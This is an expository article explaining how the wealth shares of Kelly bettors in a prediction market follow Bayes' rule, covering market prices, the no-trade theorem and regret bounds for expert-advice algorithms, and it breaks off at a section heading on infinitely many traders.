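# How the wealth of log-utility traders follows Bayes' rule

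## What are a Kelly bettor, a market price and a posterior?

A prediction market is a market for contracts whose payoff depends on an uncertain event, such as the result of an election. Traders buy if they think the event is likely and sell if they think it is unlikely, and observers commonly read the price at which buying and selling balance as a probability. If every trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, this price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Each trader's share of the total wealth then changes exactly as the probability of a hypothesis does under Bayes' rule, which specifies how the probabilities of competing hypotheses should change when evidence comes in.

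### Odds, securities and prices

When a bookmaker quotes odds of b to 1, a bettor who risks one dollar gains b dollars if the event happens and loses the dollar if it does not. Economists prefer to describe the same gamble as buying state securities, also called Arrow securities, each of which pays one dollar if a given outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. A winning one-dollar bet returns 1 + b dollars, including the stake, which is the payoff of 1 + b securities. Each security therefore costs 1/(1 + b) dollars, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a price of 25 cents. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) uses this price form in its analysis.

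Suppose a market offers, for every possible outcome, a state security that pays one dollar if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. A trader who buys one of each will collect exactly one dollar whatever happens, so the prices must add up to one dollar, at least where no organiser takes a cut. If they added up to less, anyone could buy the full set for a sure profit. More complicated assets are bundles of state securities, and *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) explains that the price of a bundle follows from the prices of its parts. Theorists therefore lose little by working with such simple contracts.

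The market price of a state security is the price at which purchases and sales balance. It has the form of a probability, since it lies between 0 and 1 and the prices of all the outcomes sum to 1, but it need not be accurate. Beygelzimer and colleagues' basic model assumes that traders are "price takers", meaning that each treats the price as fixed and ignores her own effect on it. The model also assumes that traders do not treat the price as evidence, although a real trader who thinks an event has a 40 per cent chance and finds the market at 25 cents might well wonder what the sellers know.

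### How much a Kelly bettor stakes

A trader who finds favourable odds still has to decide how much to bet. For example, a bettor starts with 100 dollars, and a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. An opponent offers even money on heads (odds of 1 to 1, or a price of 50 cents) for as many tosses as the bettor likes.

Staking everything on every toss gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20 per cent a toss and reaches about 3,830 dollars after twenty tosses. But that average comes entirely from one case, twenty heads in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 27,000 and leaves the bettor with some 105 million dollars. In every other case she has nothing. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, pointed out that a gambler who bets this way indefinitely will go broke with probability one.

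Suppose she stakes a fixed fraction f of her current wealth instead. Each head multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each tail multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long run about 60 per cent of the tosses are heads, so the logarithm of her wealth grows, per toss, at an average rate of

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in log wealth on one toss, so the stake that maximises expected log wealth maximises long-run growth. The best value of f is 0.2, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The table compares it with other stakes over 100 tosses with exactly 60 heads.

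| Fraction staked | Growth of expected wealth per toss | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails, from 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 450 dollars |
| 20% | 4% | 749 dollars |
| 40% | 8% | 78 dollars |
| 50% | 10% | 3.34 dollars |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |

The two columns diverge above 20 per cent. A bettor who stakes half her wealth has a higher expected return on every toss than one who stakes 20 per cent, but she loses nearly everything in the long run. Wealth tends to zero above a critical fraction, about 39 per cent for this coin, even though every bet is favourable. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), credits this observation to Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage.

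Kelly justified the logarithm by the way wealth multiplies from bet to bet, not by a theory of how much people enjoy money. In his words, "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it. The argument fails when winnings don't compound. In Kelly's example, a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest the winnings should put the dollar wherever the expected return is highest. When winnings do compound, Kelly showed that his gambler will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He left open how the rule compares with strategies that vary over time. Breiman answered much of that question by showing that no strategy does better in the long run. If a strategy stays far enough from the log-maximising bets, its wealth shrinks towards zero relative to the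 Kelly bettor's. Under a mild technical condition, the rule also minimises the expected number of bets needed to reach a target fortune, in the limit as the target grows large.

Economists have objected to the rule as advice because maximising expected log wealth is only one attitude to risk among many. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, associate this objection above all with Paul Samuelson. Kelly had conceded part of it, acknowledging that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke. The objection concerns whether people should bet this way, or do. It doesn't affect the equivalence with Bayes' rule, which assumes that the traders maximise expected log wealth. A trader who does this, for whatever reason, is a log-utility trader or Kelly bettor.

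For a security at any market price m, a Kelly bettor who believes the event has probability p, with p above m, spends the fraction

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

of her wealth on it. The formula comes from the same maximisation as before. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and by 1 − f if it does not, and this value of f maximises the expected logarithm. With a belief of 0.40 and a price of 0.25, the stake is 0.15/0.75, or one fifth. If p is below m she bets against the event, by the same rule applied to the opposite outcome.

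When there are several outcomes, it is easier to describe the bettor as spending all her wealth on the state securities, divided in proportion to her probabilities for the outcomes. With 100 dollars and the beliefs just given, she spends 40 dollars on "yes" at 25 cents and 60 dollars on "no" at 75 cents, which buys 160 "yes" securities and 80 "no" securities. Holding 80 of each is the same as keeping 80 dollars in cash, because together they pay 80 dollars whatever the outcome. The other 80 "yes" securities cost 20 dollars, which is the bet given by the Kelly fraction.

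The prices don't affect how she divides her money. Kelly thought this remarkable, and Breiman stated it as a proposition for any set of mutually exclusive outcomes, omitting the proof as a simple computation. If she puts a fraction a of her wealth on an outcome with price m, and it occurs, her wealth is multiplied by a/m, whose logarithm is ln a − ln m. Her choice of a doesn't change the price term, so her expected log wealth is largest when each fraction equals her probability for that outcome. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, phrase the rule as "bet its beliefs". The rule assumes that the organiser takes no cut. Kelly found that with a cut, the bettor holds some cash back and the odds matter again.

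### Bayes' rule

A Bayesian starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. After seeing an outcome, the Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of that outcome under the hypothesis. Dividing each product by the sum of these products over all hypotheses gives the posterior probabilities, which add up to one.

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads with probability 0.8, and each hypothesis has a prior of one half. The probability of heads on the first toss is the average of the two predictions, weighted by the priors, which is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If the first toss lands heads, the posterior of the biased coin is 0.40/0.65, about 0.615, and that of the fair coin is 0.25/0.65, about 0.385. The probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 0.685, because the hypothesis that favours heads now has more weight. A second head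 raises the posterior of the biased coin to about 0.72. A tail on the third toss lowers it to about 0.51, because tails is two and a half times as probable under the fair coin as under the biased one.

### Measuring a forecaster

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. A forecast of 0.8 for heads has a log loss of 0.22 nats if heads comes up and 1.61 nats if tails does.

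Relative entropy is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is true. For outcomes with true probabilities q and forecast probabilities r, it is the sum of q × ln(q/r). If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a forecaster always says 50 per cent, the relative entropy is 0.020 nats per toss. This is also the growth rate of the Kelly bettor who staked a fifth of her wealth on that coin at even money. In Arcos and colleagues' restatement of Kelly's result, a bettor's long-run growth rate is the relative entropy from the truth to the odds, minus that from the truth to her own bets. Her wealth therefore grows in the long run if her bets are closer to the truth than the odds are. A bettor who believed this coin had a 0.8 chance of heads would be 0.105 nats from the truth, five times as far as the even-money price. To maximise her expected log wealth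 under that belief, she would stake 60 per cent of her wealth on each toss, and her log wealth would fall by about 0.085 nats a toss on average.

Regret is a forecaster's total loss minus that of a chosen comparison forecaster, usually the best one in hindsight. Over the two heads above, the Bayesian with two hypotheses has a total log loss of 0.81 nats. The biased-coin hypothesis has a loss of 0.45, so her regret against the better of her two hypotheses is 0.36 nats. Regret depends on the comparison chosen. Beygelzimer and colleagues compare a market with its best participant, whereas Easley and colleagues compare a trader with the best of all fixed forecasts. After two heads, the best fixed forecast is certain heads, which has no loss, so the Bayesian's regret against it is 0.81 nats.

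Misspecification means that the true process is not among the hypotheses or, in a market, among the traders' beliefs. Easley and colleagues show that when one hypothesis has the smallest relative entropy from the truth, its posterior tends to one even though it is false. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the Bayesian who considers only 0.5 and 0.8 as probabilities of heads will become certain that it is fair.

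### The equivalence and where it came from

We can replace each hypothesis with a Kelly bettor who believes it, and each prior with that bettor's share of the total wealth. One trader thinks the coin is fair, another thinks it lands heads with probability 0.8, and each has 50 dollars. The market price of the heads security is then 65 cents, which matches the Bayesian's probability of heads. If heads comes up, the second trader ends the round with 61.54 dollars and the first with 38.46, and their shares of the total wealth equal the posteriors of the two hypotheses. The payouts alone raise the next price to 68.5 cents, without either trader changing her beliefs. The match holds in every round, for any number of traders and outcomes.

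The pricing half of the result came first. Beygelzimer and colleagues trace it to Mark Rubinstein's work in the 1970s on markets of log-utility investors, which began with *An aggregation theorem for securities markets* (1974). In papers from 1992 and 1993, Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied whether markets shift wealth towards traders with accurate beliefs, and they wrote in a later survey that "the market is a Bayesian learner". In 2012, Beygelzimer and colleagues applied the result to prediction markets and connected it to learning theory by bounding the market's regret relative to its best trader.

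## Why do wealth shares follow Bayes' rule?

Suppose every trader divides her wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to her beliefs, as a Kelly bettor does. The market price of each outcome is then the sum of the traders' probabilities for it, weighted by their wealth shares. When an outcome occurs, each trader's new wealth share is her old share times the probability she gave that outcome, divided by its price. This is Bayes' rule, with the old wealth shares as the prior and the new ones as the posterior.

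### The price and the payout

We measure money in units of the traders' total wealth, so trader i starts with a share w_i and the shares add up to one. She assigns probability p_i(s) to outcome s, so she spends w_i × p_i(s) on the security for s.

The price depends on how many of these securities exist. Between them the traders spend one unit, their whole wealth. If the organiser neither keeps nor adds any money, the payout must also be one unit whichever outcome occurs. The traders together must then hold exactly one security for each outcome, divided into fractions, and its price is all the money they spend on it:

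p(s) = sum over all traders of w_i × p_i(s).

This is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. The prices of the outcomes add up to one because each trader's probabilities do.

Trader i's money buys her the fraction w_i × p_i(s) / p(s) of the security for s. If s occurs, that fraction pays out and her other securities are worthless, so her new wealth share is

new w_i = w_i × p_i(s) / p(s).

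After outcome s, trader i's wealth share equals the posterior probability of a hypothesis that had prior w_i and gave s the probability p_i(s). The market price of s is the sum of w_j p_j(s) over all traders j, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. The wealth shares follow Bayes' rule even if all the traders' beliefs are badly wrong.

### Two traders, one event

Ann and Ben each have 50 dollars. Ann thinks an event has a probability of 0.6, and Ben thinks 0.1. The table shows how they divide their money and what they own afterwards.

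| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on "yes" | 30 dollars | 5 dollars | 35 dollars |
| Spent on "no" | 20 dollars | 45 dollars | 65 dollars |
| Wealth if the event occurs | 85.71 dollars | 14.29 dollars | 100 dollars |
| Wealth if it does not | 30.77 dollars | 69.23 dollars | 100 dollars |

The price of "yes" is 0.35, the average of Ann's 0.6 and Ben's 0.1. If the event occurs, Ann owns 6/7 of the wealth and Ben owns 1/7. A Bayesian who began with equal priors on the two hypotheses would have posteriors of 6/7 and 1/7. If Ann and Ben then bet on another event of the same kind, the price is 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, or about 0.53.

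The same bet looks more familiar if each trader keeps some cash and buys only one side. The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derive the price this way, in reply to Charles Manski, who had asked what justifies reading such prices as probabilities. A trader with log utility wants to buy

wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

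securities, where a negative number means that she sells. At 35 cents Ann wants to buy about 55 "yes" securities and Ben wants to sell about 55. Because demand rises in a straight line with belief, purchases and sales cancel when the wealth-weighted gaps between beliefs and price add up to zero, which happens at the weighted average. If wealth has no connection with belief, that average equals the plain mean of the traders' beliefs. Most other utility functions give a curved demand, and the price then need not be an average of this kind.

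The price cancels when we compare two traders' wealth. Each "yes" multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and each "no" multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. If they start with equal wealth, Ann has 8/11 of the total after one "yes" and one "no", in either order. After many rounds, a trader's share equals her starting share times the probability she gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, divided by the probability implied by the market prices. Since no share can exceed one, this formula limits how far the market's total log loss can exceed any trader's. The formula holds even if her forecasts change from round to round and depend on past outcomes, so a trader can represent any forecasting method, including one that learns.

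The full dictionary is as follows.

| Bayesian reasoning | Market of log-utility traders |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Trader |
| Prior probability | Starting wealth share |
| Probability of an outcome under the hypothesis | Trader's belief |
| Predictive probability | Market price |
| Update on the outcome | Payout |
| Posterior probability | Wealth share after the payout |
| Hypothesis that gave the outcome probability zero | Trader who has lost everything |

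The entry for the prior deserves the most suspicion. People acquire wealth through inheritance, luck and success in unrelated businesses, and Blume and Easley point out that the average belief has no reason to be correct at the start. Ann and Ben's starting wealth is a prior that treats 0.6 and 0.1 as equally likely and rules out every other value. Beygelzimer and colleagues state that the market makes the best use of past evidence if the true behaviour of the world was itself drawn from the starting distribution of wealth. Without that condition, the market still updates as a Bayesian would, but nobody chose its prior for accuracy.

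### A hundred stubborn traders

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a larger market with 100 full-Kelly traders who started with equal wealth. They drew each trader's belief at random between 0 and 1 and kept it fixed. The traders bet on 150 repetitions of an event whose true probability, unknown to them, was 0.5. The market price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, and it moved only because wealth passed between the traders.

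After 15 repetitions the event had occurred 10 times. Beygelzimer and colleagues plotted each trader's wealth against her belief and compared the plot with a Beta(11, 6) curve. This curve is the posterior for an unknown probability after 10 successes in 15 trials if every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. They call the fit "essentially perfect". In an earlier version of the paper, they showed a run with 3 successes in 15, where wealth followed a Beta(4, 13) curve equally well.

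This fit follows from the algebra, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but isn't independent evidence for it. A trader who always puts the probability of success at x gives the observed sequence of ten successes and five failures a probability of x^10 × (1 − x)^5. Her wealth share is proportional to this number, and the Beta(11, 6) curve is the same expression, scaled so that the area under it is one. The richest traders have beliefs near 2/3. The price is close to the mean of the curve, 11/17 or about 0.65, which is slightly below the observed frequency because the even spread of starting beliefs counts as one extra success and one extra failure. The match is approximate with only 100 random beliefs and becomes exact as the number of traders grows.

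Beygelzimer and colleagues also find empirically that when only some traders are Kelly bettors, wealth still moves among those traders by Bayes' rule. This too follows from the algebra. Whatever sets the price, the payout multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by her belief divided by the price, so the price cancels when we compare two such bettors. But in a mixed market, the price may no longer be the average of their beliefs.

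### Traders who save and consume

So far the traders have reinvested all their winnings. Economists usually study people who also consume part of their wealth, and the equivalence also holds for them if they are equally patient. Massari (2020), in *Price Probabilities*, credits this version to Rubinstein and to Blume and Easley.

In the version in Blume and Easley's survey, traders live forever and receive income in each period. One of two states, A or B, occurs each period, with probabilities that never change. A trader values a stream of consumption by adding up the expected logarithm of her consumption in each period, discounted by a factor β per period, where β is below 1 and measures her patience. Her best plan is to consume a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each period and invest the rest in state securities for the next period, in proportion to her beliefs. Her wealth includes the present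 value of all her future income, because she can sell claims to that income in advance.

Suppose the economy produces 100 units of the good every period and β is 0.9 for both Ann and Ben. Total wealth is then 1,000 units. Ann and Ben have 500 each, so each consumes 50 and invests 450. Ann puts 270 units into securities for state A and Ben puts in 45, for a total of 315. Total wealth in the next period will again be 1,000, so there must be 1,000 such securities, and each costs 0.315. The securities for state B cost 0.585. The prices add up to 0.9 because a certain unit in the next period is worth only 0.9 units today. Dividing the prices by 0.9 gives 0.35 for A, as before. If A occurs, Ann owns 6/7 of the wealth, and since both traders consume a tenth of what they have, she also consumes 6/7 of the output.

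Log utility makes traders invest in proportion to their beliefs and save the same fraction of their wealth at every price. In general, a higher return gives people a reason to save more, because saving earns more, and a reason to save less, because they need less savings to reach the same future consumption. Massari notes that these effects cancel for log-utility traders.

If traders differ in patience, their consumption and wealth shares drift for reasons unrelated to evidence. If Ben's discount factor were 0.95 and Ann's were 0.9, the ratio of his wealth to hers would grow by about 5.6 per cent every period, on top of any change due to their forecasts. Over fifty periods this would multiply the ratio by about 15, as much as a strong run of evidence in his favour would.

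Blume and Easley, like Massari, also keep total output constant. Dropping this assumption changes only the pricing half of the result. If output in state A were half of output in state B, goods would be scarcer in A, and traders would pay extra for securities that pay off there. Ann and Ben's average belief would still be 0.35, but the price of A, scaled so the two prices add up to one, would be about 0.52. Their shares of consumption would still follow Bayes' rule, since scarcity reduces both traders' consumption in the same proportion.

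### What else the result needs

The derivation assumed that traders can buy a security for every outcome. If Ann and Ben agree about the chance of rain but disagree about whether the rain will turn to snow, a market that offers only "rain" and "no rain" gives them nothing to bet on. If it snows, a Bayesian would shift weight toward whichever of them thought snow more likely, but their shares of wealth would not change.

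Worse outcomes are possible with other utility functions. Blume and Easley construct an economy with a single asset, in which one investor knows the true return and another always overestimates it and therefore saves more. The investor with correct beliefs starts with half of the pair's wealth and has under 3 per cent by the tenth period, because he has no security with which to bet against the optimist's mistake. Neither investor has log utility, and the optimist's extra saving depends on that, so the example doesn't show that an accurate log-utility trader would lose wealth in the same way. Blume and Easley (2006) conclude more generally in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich* that in incomplete markets a trader's survival can depend on her utility function as well as on her beliefs and patience.

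Fees make wealth shift less than Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the organiser charges $1.04 for a pair of securities, one "yes" and one "no", that together pay $1. Ann and Ben's bets then balance when "yes" costs about 36.4 cents and "no" about 67.6 cents. If the event occurs, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's rises by a factor of about 5.3, rather than the 6 given by Bayes' rule. A third trader with a belief of 0.35 would find both securities too expensive and stay out, so her wealth would be the same whatever the outcome.

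Outside income changes the weights without any evidence. If Ben loses the first bet and then adds 71.43 dollars from his salary, he again has as much as Ann, and the price returns to 0.35 as if the event had never occurred. Income doesn't cause this problem in Blume and Easley's economy, because traders can sell it in advance, so it already counts in their starting wealth. The problem arises with income they can't sell in advance, such as most people's future wages.

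Wolfers and Zitzewitz also require that the event affect a trader's wealth only through the market. A farmer who has 50 dollars and would lose 20 of them in a drought will buy 20 drought securities as insurance if the price equals her own estimate of the probability of a drought. Unless other people have the opposite exposure, these purchases push the price above the average belief.

#### Traders who know that they move the price

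Each trader must also take the price as fixed, which is an odd assumption for Ann because she owns half the money in the market. Suppose she knows that Ben will put 5 dollars on "yes" and 45 on "no" whatever she does. To maximise her expected log wealth, she should put about 36 per cent of her money on "yes" instead of 60 per cent, which keeps the price down to about 23 cents. She ends with 78 dollars instead of 86 if the event occurs and 42 instead of 31 if it doesn't, which gives her a higher expected log wealth.

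Wealth still follows the formula in this case, but with 0.36 in place of Ann's true belief. The update is correct for the beliefs that traders' bets imply, but these can differ from what the traders actually believe. The difference fades when every trader is small relative to the market. According to Easley and colleagues, economics research about which traders survive and computer science research about learning in asset markets both assume price-taking.

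#### Why don't the traders learn from the price?

The remaining assumption, that Ben sees a price of 0.35 and keeps his belief of 0.1, has drawn the most serious objection.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) distinguishes three ways a market can predict. It can balance the beliefs of different traders, shift wealth towards the more accurate traders, and let traders learn from prices what others know. The equivalence with Bayes' rule uses the first two and assumes that traders do not learn from prices.

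Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that traders who do learn from one another may not trade at all. Their theorem assumes that earlier trading has left no exchange that could benefit one trader without harming another. The traders, who dislike risk, then receive private information. They agree on how to interpret it, though they may have different priors about the event. It is also common knowledge that any proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone, meaning that all of them know it, all know that all know it, and so on. Under these conditions, the private information does not lead them to trade.

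Their example shows how the reasoning unfolds. Cora and Dan consider an even-money bet in which Cora wins if an event occurs. A signal with five possible values carries information about the event, and both know these probabilities:

| Signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurs | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Event does not occur | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

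Cora can tell only whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Dan can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the signal is 3. Cora knows that it is 3 or 4, so she assigns the event a probability of 2/3. Dan knows that it is 2 or 3, so he assigns the event a probability of 1/3. If each considers only this information, both accept the bet.

But Dan would refuse if he saw a 1, since the event would then be likely. So when Cora sees "1 or 2", she can infer from Dan's acceptance that the signal is 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. She should also refuse at 5. Dan can work this out, so when he sees "4 or 5" he should take Cora's acceptance to mean 4, which is bad for him, and refuse. Both could accept only at 3, where the event has an even chance and the bet is worth nothing to either of them. If they dislike risk even slightly, they won't bet. The economist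 Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would not join a club willing to admit him.

Beygelzimer and colleagues accept that, in theory, a rational trader among rational opponents should bet nothing, because in equilibrium the price is at least as informative as her own belief. They answer that in practice people do agree to disagree, and trade happens. This explains why the model might describe real traders, but it doesn't show that they are wise to bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues themselves cite the online contest ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of the forecasts outperformed 99.7 per cent of the participants, so most of them would have done better by submitting that average.

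A better defence is that Milgrom and Stokey's theorem assumes an earlier round of trading has already taken place, and Ann and Ben's bet is that earlier round. They each hold 50 dollars in cash and have different opinions, so each expects to gain from betting. If they disagree because of different priors and not private information, Ben can understand why Ann is buying and still think she is wrong.

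This defence fits poorly with the pooling of private information, which many people value in prediction markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest treating each belief as a noisy private signal, in which case the average can be an efficient estimate of the true probability. But then each trader could learn from the others' beliefs, and it's hard to explain why they would ignore that information.

If traders give the price some weight, wealth moves more slowly. If Ann and Ben each move their beliefs halfway towards 0.35, Ann to 0.475 and Ben to 0.225, the price stays at 0.35, but after the event Ann owns about 68 per cent of the wealth instead of 86. If both adopt the price as their own belief, they stop betting and wealth stops moving.

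Prices can follow Bayes' rule even without trade. Milgrom and Stokey show that when markets reopen after the traders have received their private signals, there is an equilibrium in which nobody trades and the prices reveal all the information. Up to scaling, the new price of each outcome is its old price times the probability of the combined signals given that outcome, which is Bayes' rule with the old prices as the prior. Here the traders' beliefs change, but their wealth stays the same.

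## How close does the market come to its best trader?

Over any sequence of outcomes, the market's total log loss exceeds trader i's by at most ln(1/w_i), where w_i is her initial share of the market's wealth. If 1,000 traders start with equal wealth, the bound is about 6.9 nats, however many times they bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues took the result from learning theory, where it applies to a forecaster who combines the advice of several experts.

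### The proof

Trader i's wealth share grows by the ratio of her probability for the whole sequence of outcomes to the market's. If L is the market's total log loss and L_i is hers, this means that

final w_i = w_i × e^(L − L_i).

No trader can own more than all the wealth, so the right-hand side is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes are generated, so the bound holds even if an opponent watches the prices and chooses each outcome to make the market do as badly as possible. Whenever the market's log loss on an outcome is larger than trader i's, she gains wealth, and her forecasts get more weight in the next price. Once she owns nearly all the wealth, the price is nearly her own forecast, and the market can hardly do worse than she does.

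The equation also gives the market's exact regret against a trader, which is the logarithm of the factor by which her wealth share has grown. After one "yes" and one "no", Ann's share had risen from 1/2 to 8/11, so the market's regret against her is ln(16/11), or 0.37 nats. The bound is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

The market never beats its best trader over a whole run. Wealth shares always add up to one, so some trader must finish with at least the share she started with, and her total loss is no greater than the market's.

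The smallest worst-case regret that any forecaster can guarantee against N experts is the logarithm of a sum over all possible sequences of outcomes, where each sequence contributes the highest probability that any expert gives it. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) includes a short proof of this, using a construction that Shtarkov published in 1987. The sum can't exceed N, because each expert's own probabilities add up to one, so the smallest guaranteed regret is at most ln N. The sum equals N if each expert is certain of a different sequence, so no method can guarantee less than ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, against 1,000 such experts.

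If the experts partly agree, a forecaster can improve on the market's guarantee. In a single bet between Ann and Ben, the highest probabilities are 0.6 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". They add up to 1.5, so the lowest regret a forecaster can guarantee is ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats, by forecasting 0.4. The market price of 0.35 has a regret of 0.54 nats if the event occurs. But Shtarkov's forecaster must know the number of rounds in advance and consider every possible sequence of outcomes, while the traders only have to place their next bets.

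### The market as a learning algorithm

Learning theorists call the general problem prediction with expert advice. In each round, N experts announce their forecasts, a learner announces her own, and the outcome determines everyone's loss. The learner wants low regret against the best expert, and she makes no assumptions about how good the experts are or how the outcomes arise.

A standard method gives each expert a weight. After each round, the learner computes

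new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The number η is the learning rate. Researchers have arrived at this method from several directions, and *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) lists Hedge, the multiplicative weight update and the weighted majority forecaster as names for the same algorithm.

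Under log loss, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by p^η, where p is the probability that expert gave to the outcome. When η is 1, this is Bayes' rule. If she forecasts with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, her forecast is the price in a market of log-utility traders. The market therefore carries out this algorithm, although nobody in it computes the weights. The payouts update the weights, and dividing by the price rescales them to sum to 1.

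Other losses lead to much weaker guarantees. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook, begins with a learner who must follow one of two experts in each round and loses 1 if that expert is wrong. An opponent who knows her choice can make that expert wrong and the other one right every time. After T rounds she has lost T, while the better expert has lost at most T/2. She can protect herself by choosing at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, provided the opponent fixes the losses before she draws. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, Hedge then has an expected regret of at most

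(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Raising the learning rate η reduces the first term, because the learner finds good experts sooner, but increases the second, because she reacts more to noise. The bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). For 1,000 experts, that is about 186 over 10,000 rounds and about 1,860 over a million.

No algorithm can do much better in general. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows this with an example in which a fair coin flip sets each expert's loss in each round. Every learner's expected loss over T rounds is then T/2, but when the number of experts N is large, the luckiest one loses about √((T/2) ln N) less. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) proves a similar limit for any finite number of rounds and experts.

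### Why log loss permits a constant bound

The explanation is a property called mixability, which Vladimir Vovk introduced with his aggregating algorithm around 1990. It compares the learner's loss in each round with a benchmark known as the mix loss:

−(1/η) × ln(sum over experts of weight × exp(−η × loss)).

The sum inside the logarithm is the fraction of the total weight that remains after the multiplication, before the learner rescales. Multiplying these fractions over all rounds gives the total weight that would remain if she never rescaled, which is at least expert i's share, w_i × exp(−η × L_i). The total mix loss therefore exceeds L_i by at most (1/η) × ln(1/w_i), however many rounds there are. The same bound holds for the learner's own loss if she can always find a forecast whose loss is no greater than the mix loss, whatever the outcome. A loss function is η-mixable if such a forecast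 exists for every set of expert forecasts and weights, and the aggregating algorithm chooses one.

For log loss with a learning rate η of 1, the mix loss is minus the logarithm of the experts' weighted average probability, which is exactly the loss of the market price. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) credits Vovk with observing that his algorithm reduces to a Bayesian mixture in this case. A lower learning rate weakens the guarantee to (1/η) × ln N, or 13.8 nats for 1,000 experts at a rate of one half. At rates above 1, log loss is not mixable, so the argument fails.

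Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, is not mixable at any learning rate. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one forecasts 0 while the other forecasts 1. One will have a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, so at a learning rate of 1 the mix loss is 0.38 for either outcome. The learner can't guarantee a loss that low, because every forecast is at least 0.5 away from one of the outcomes. At low rates, the gap between 0.5 and the mix loss is about η/8 a round, which accounts for the term ηT/8 in Hedge's bound. If we judge the same two experts by log loss at a learning rate of 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2 for either outcome. The mix loss is also ln 2, because the expert who was wrong loses all its weight.

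*Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) cites Vovk's proof that squared error is mixable at any learning rate up to 2 when forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The table compares the guarantees.

| Loss | Highest rate at which it is mixable | Bound on regret | With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | ln N | 6.9 |
| Squared error | 2 | (ln N)/2 | 3.5 |
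| Absolute error | None | √((T/2) ln N) | 186 |

The scales differ, since squared and absolute error never exceed 1 in a round and log loss has no upper limit. The guarantee for squared error also requires Vovk's choice of forecast. If the learner averages the experts' forecasts, as a market of log-utility traders does, the standard argument works only for learning rates up to 1/2, which gives a bound of 2 ln N, or 13.8.

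Beygelzimer and colleagues asked whether someone could design a market in which log-utility traders achieve small regret under other losses, such as squared error or zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers. For zero-one loss the answer is partly no. The coin-flipping argument applies to any method, including markets, so no trading rules can keep the worst-case regret constant.

However, low log loss carries over to squared error. In *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, Vovk (2015) studied forecasters whose total loss never exceeds that of an idealised best forecaster by more than a constant. A forecaster that meets this standard under log loss also meets it under squared error and any other computable, mixable loss that rewards honest forecasts. The converse is false. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability 1/t^0.6 in each round t, starting from the second, and the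 event never happens. The forecaster's total squared error never exceeds 4.6, but their total log loss grows without limit and reaches about 630 nats after a million rounds.

*Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) examines when regret stays constant if each expert is a Bayesian with a probability distribution over parameters. The paper scores a distribution by averaging exp(−γ × loss) over it, where γ is a positive number, and converting the result back to a loss with a logarithm. A mixture of experts then attains the mix loss exactly, whatever the original loss was. If the score is the ordinary average loss, a gap between the mixture's loss and the mix loss reappears, and regret can grow. The paper's own application concerns average loss, so a constant bound on regret under the exponential score would not be enough there.

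A forecaster may also not know which loss her audience cares about. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) describes a 2009 result by Alexey Chernov and Vovk that one algorithm can have regret of order ln N against every expert, even if a different mixable loss applies to each. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) constructs a single forecaster with a regret bound that holds simultaneously for every mixable loss that rewards honesty. The bound grows roughly as the cube root of the number of rounds.

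### Infinitely many traders
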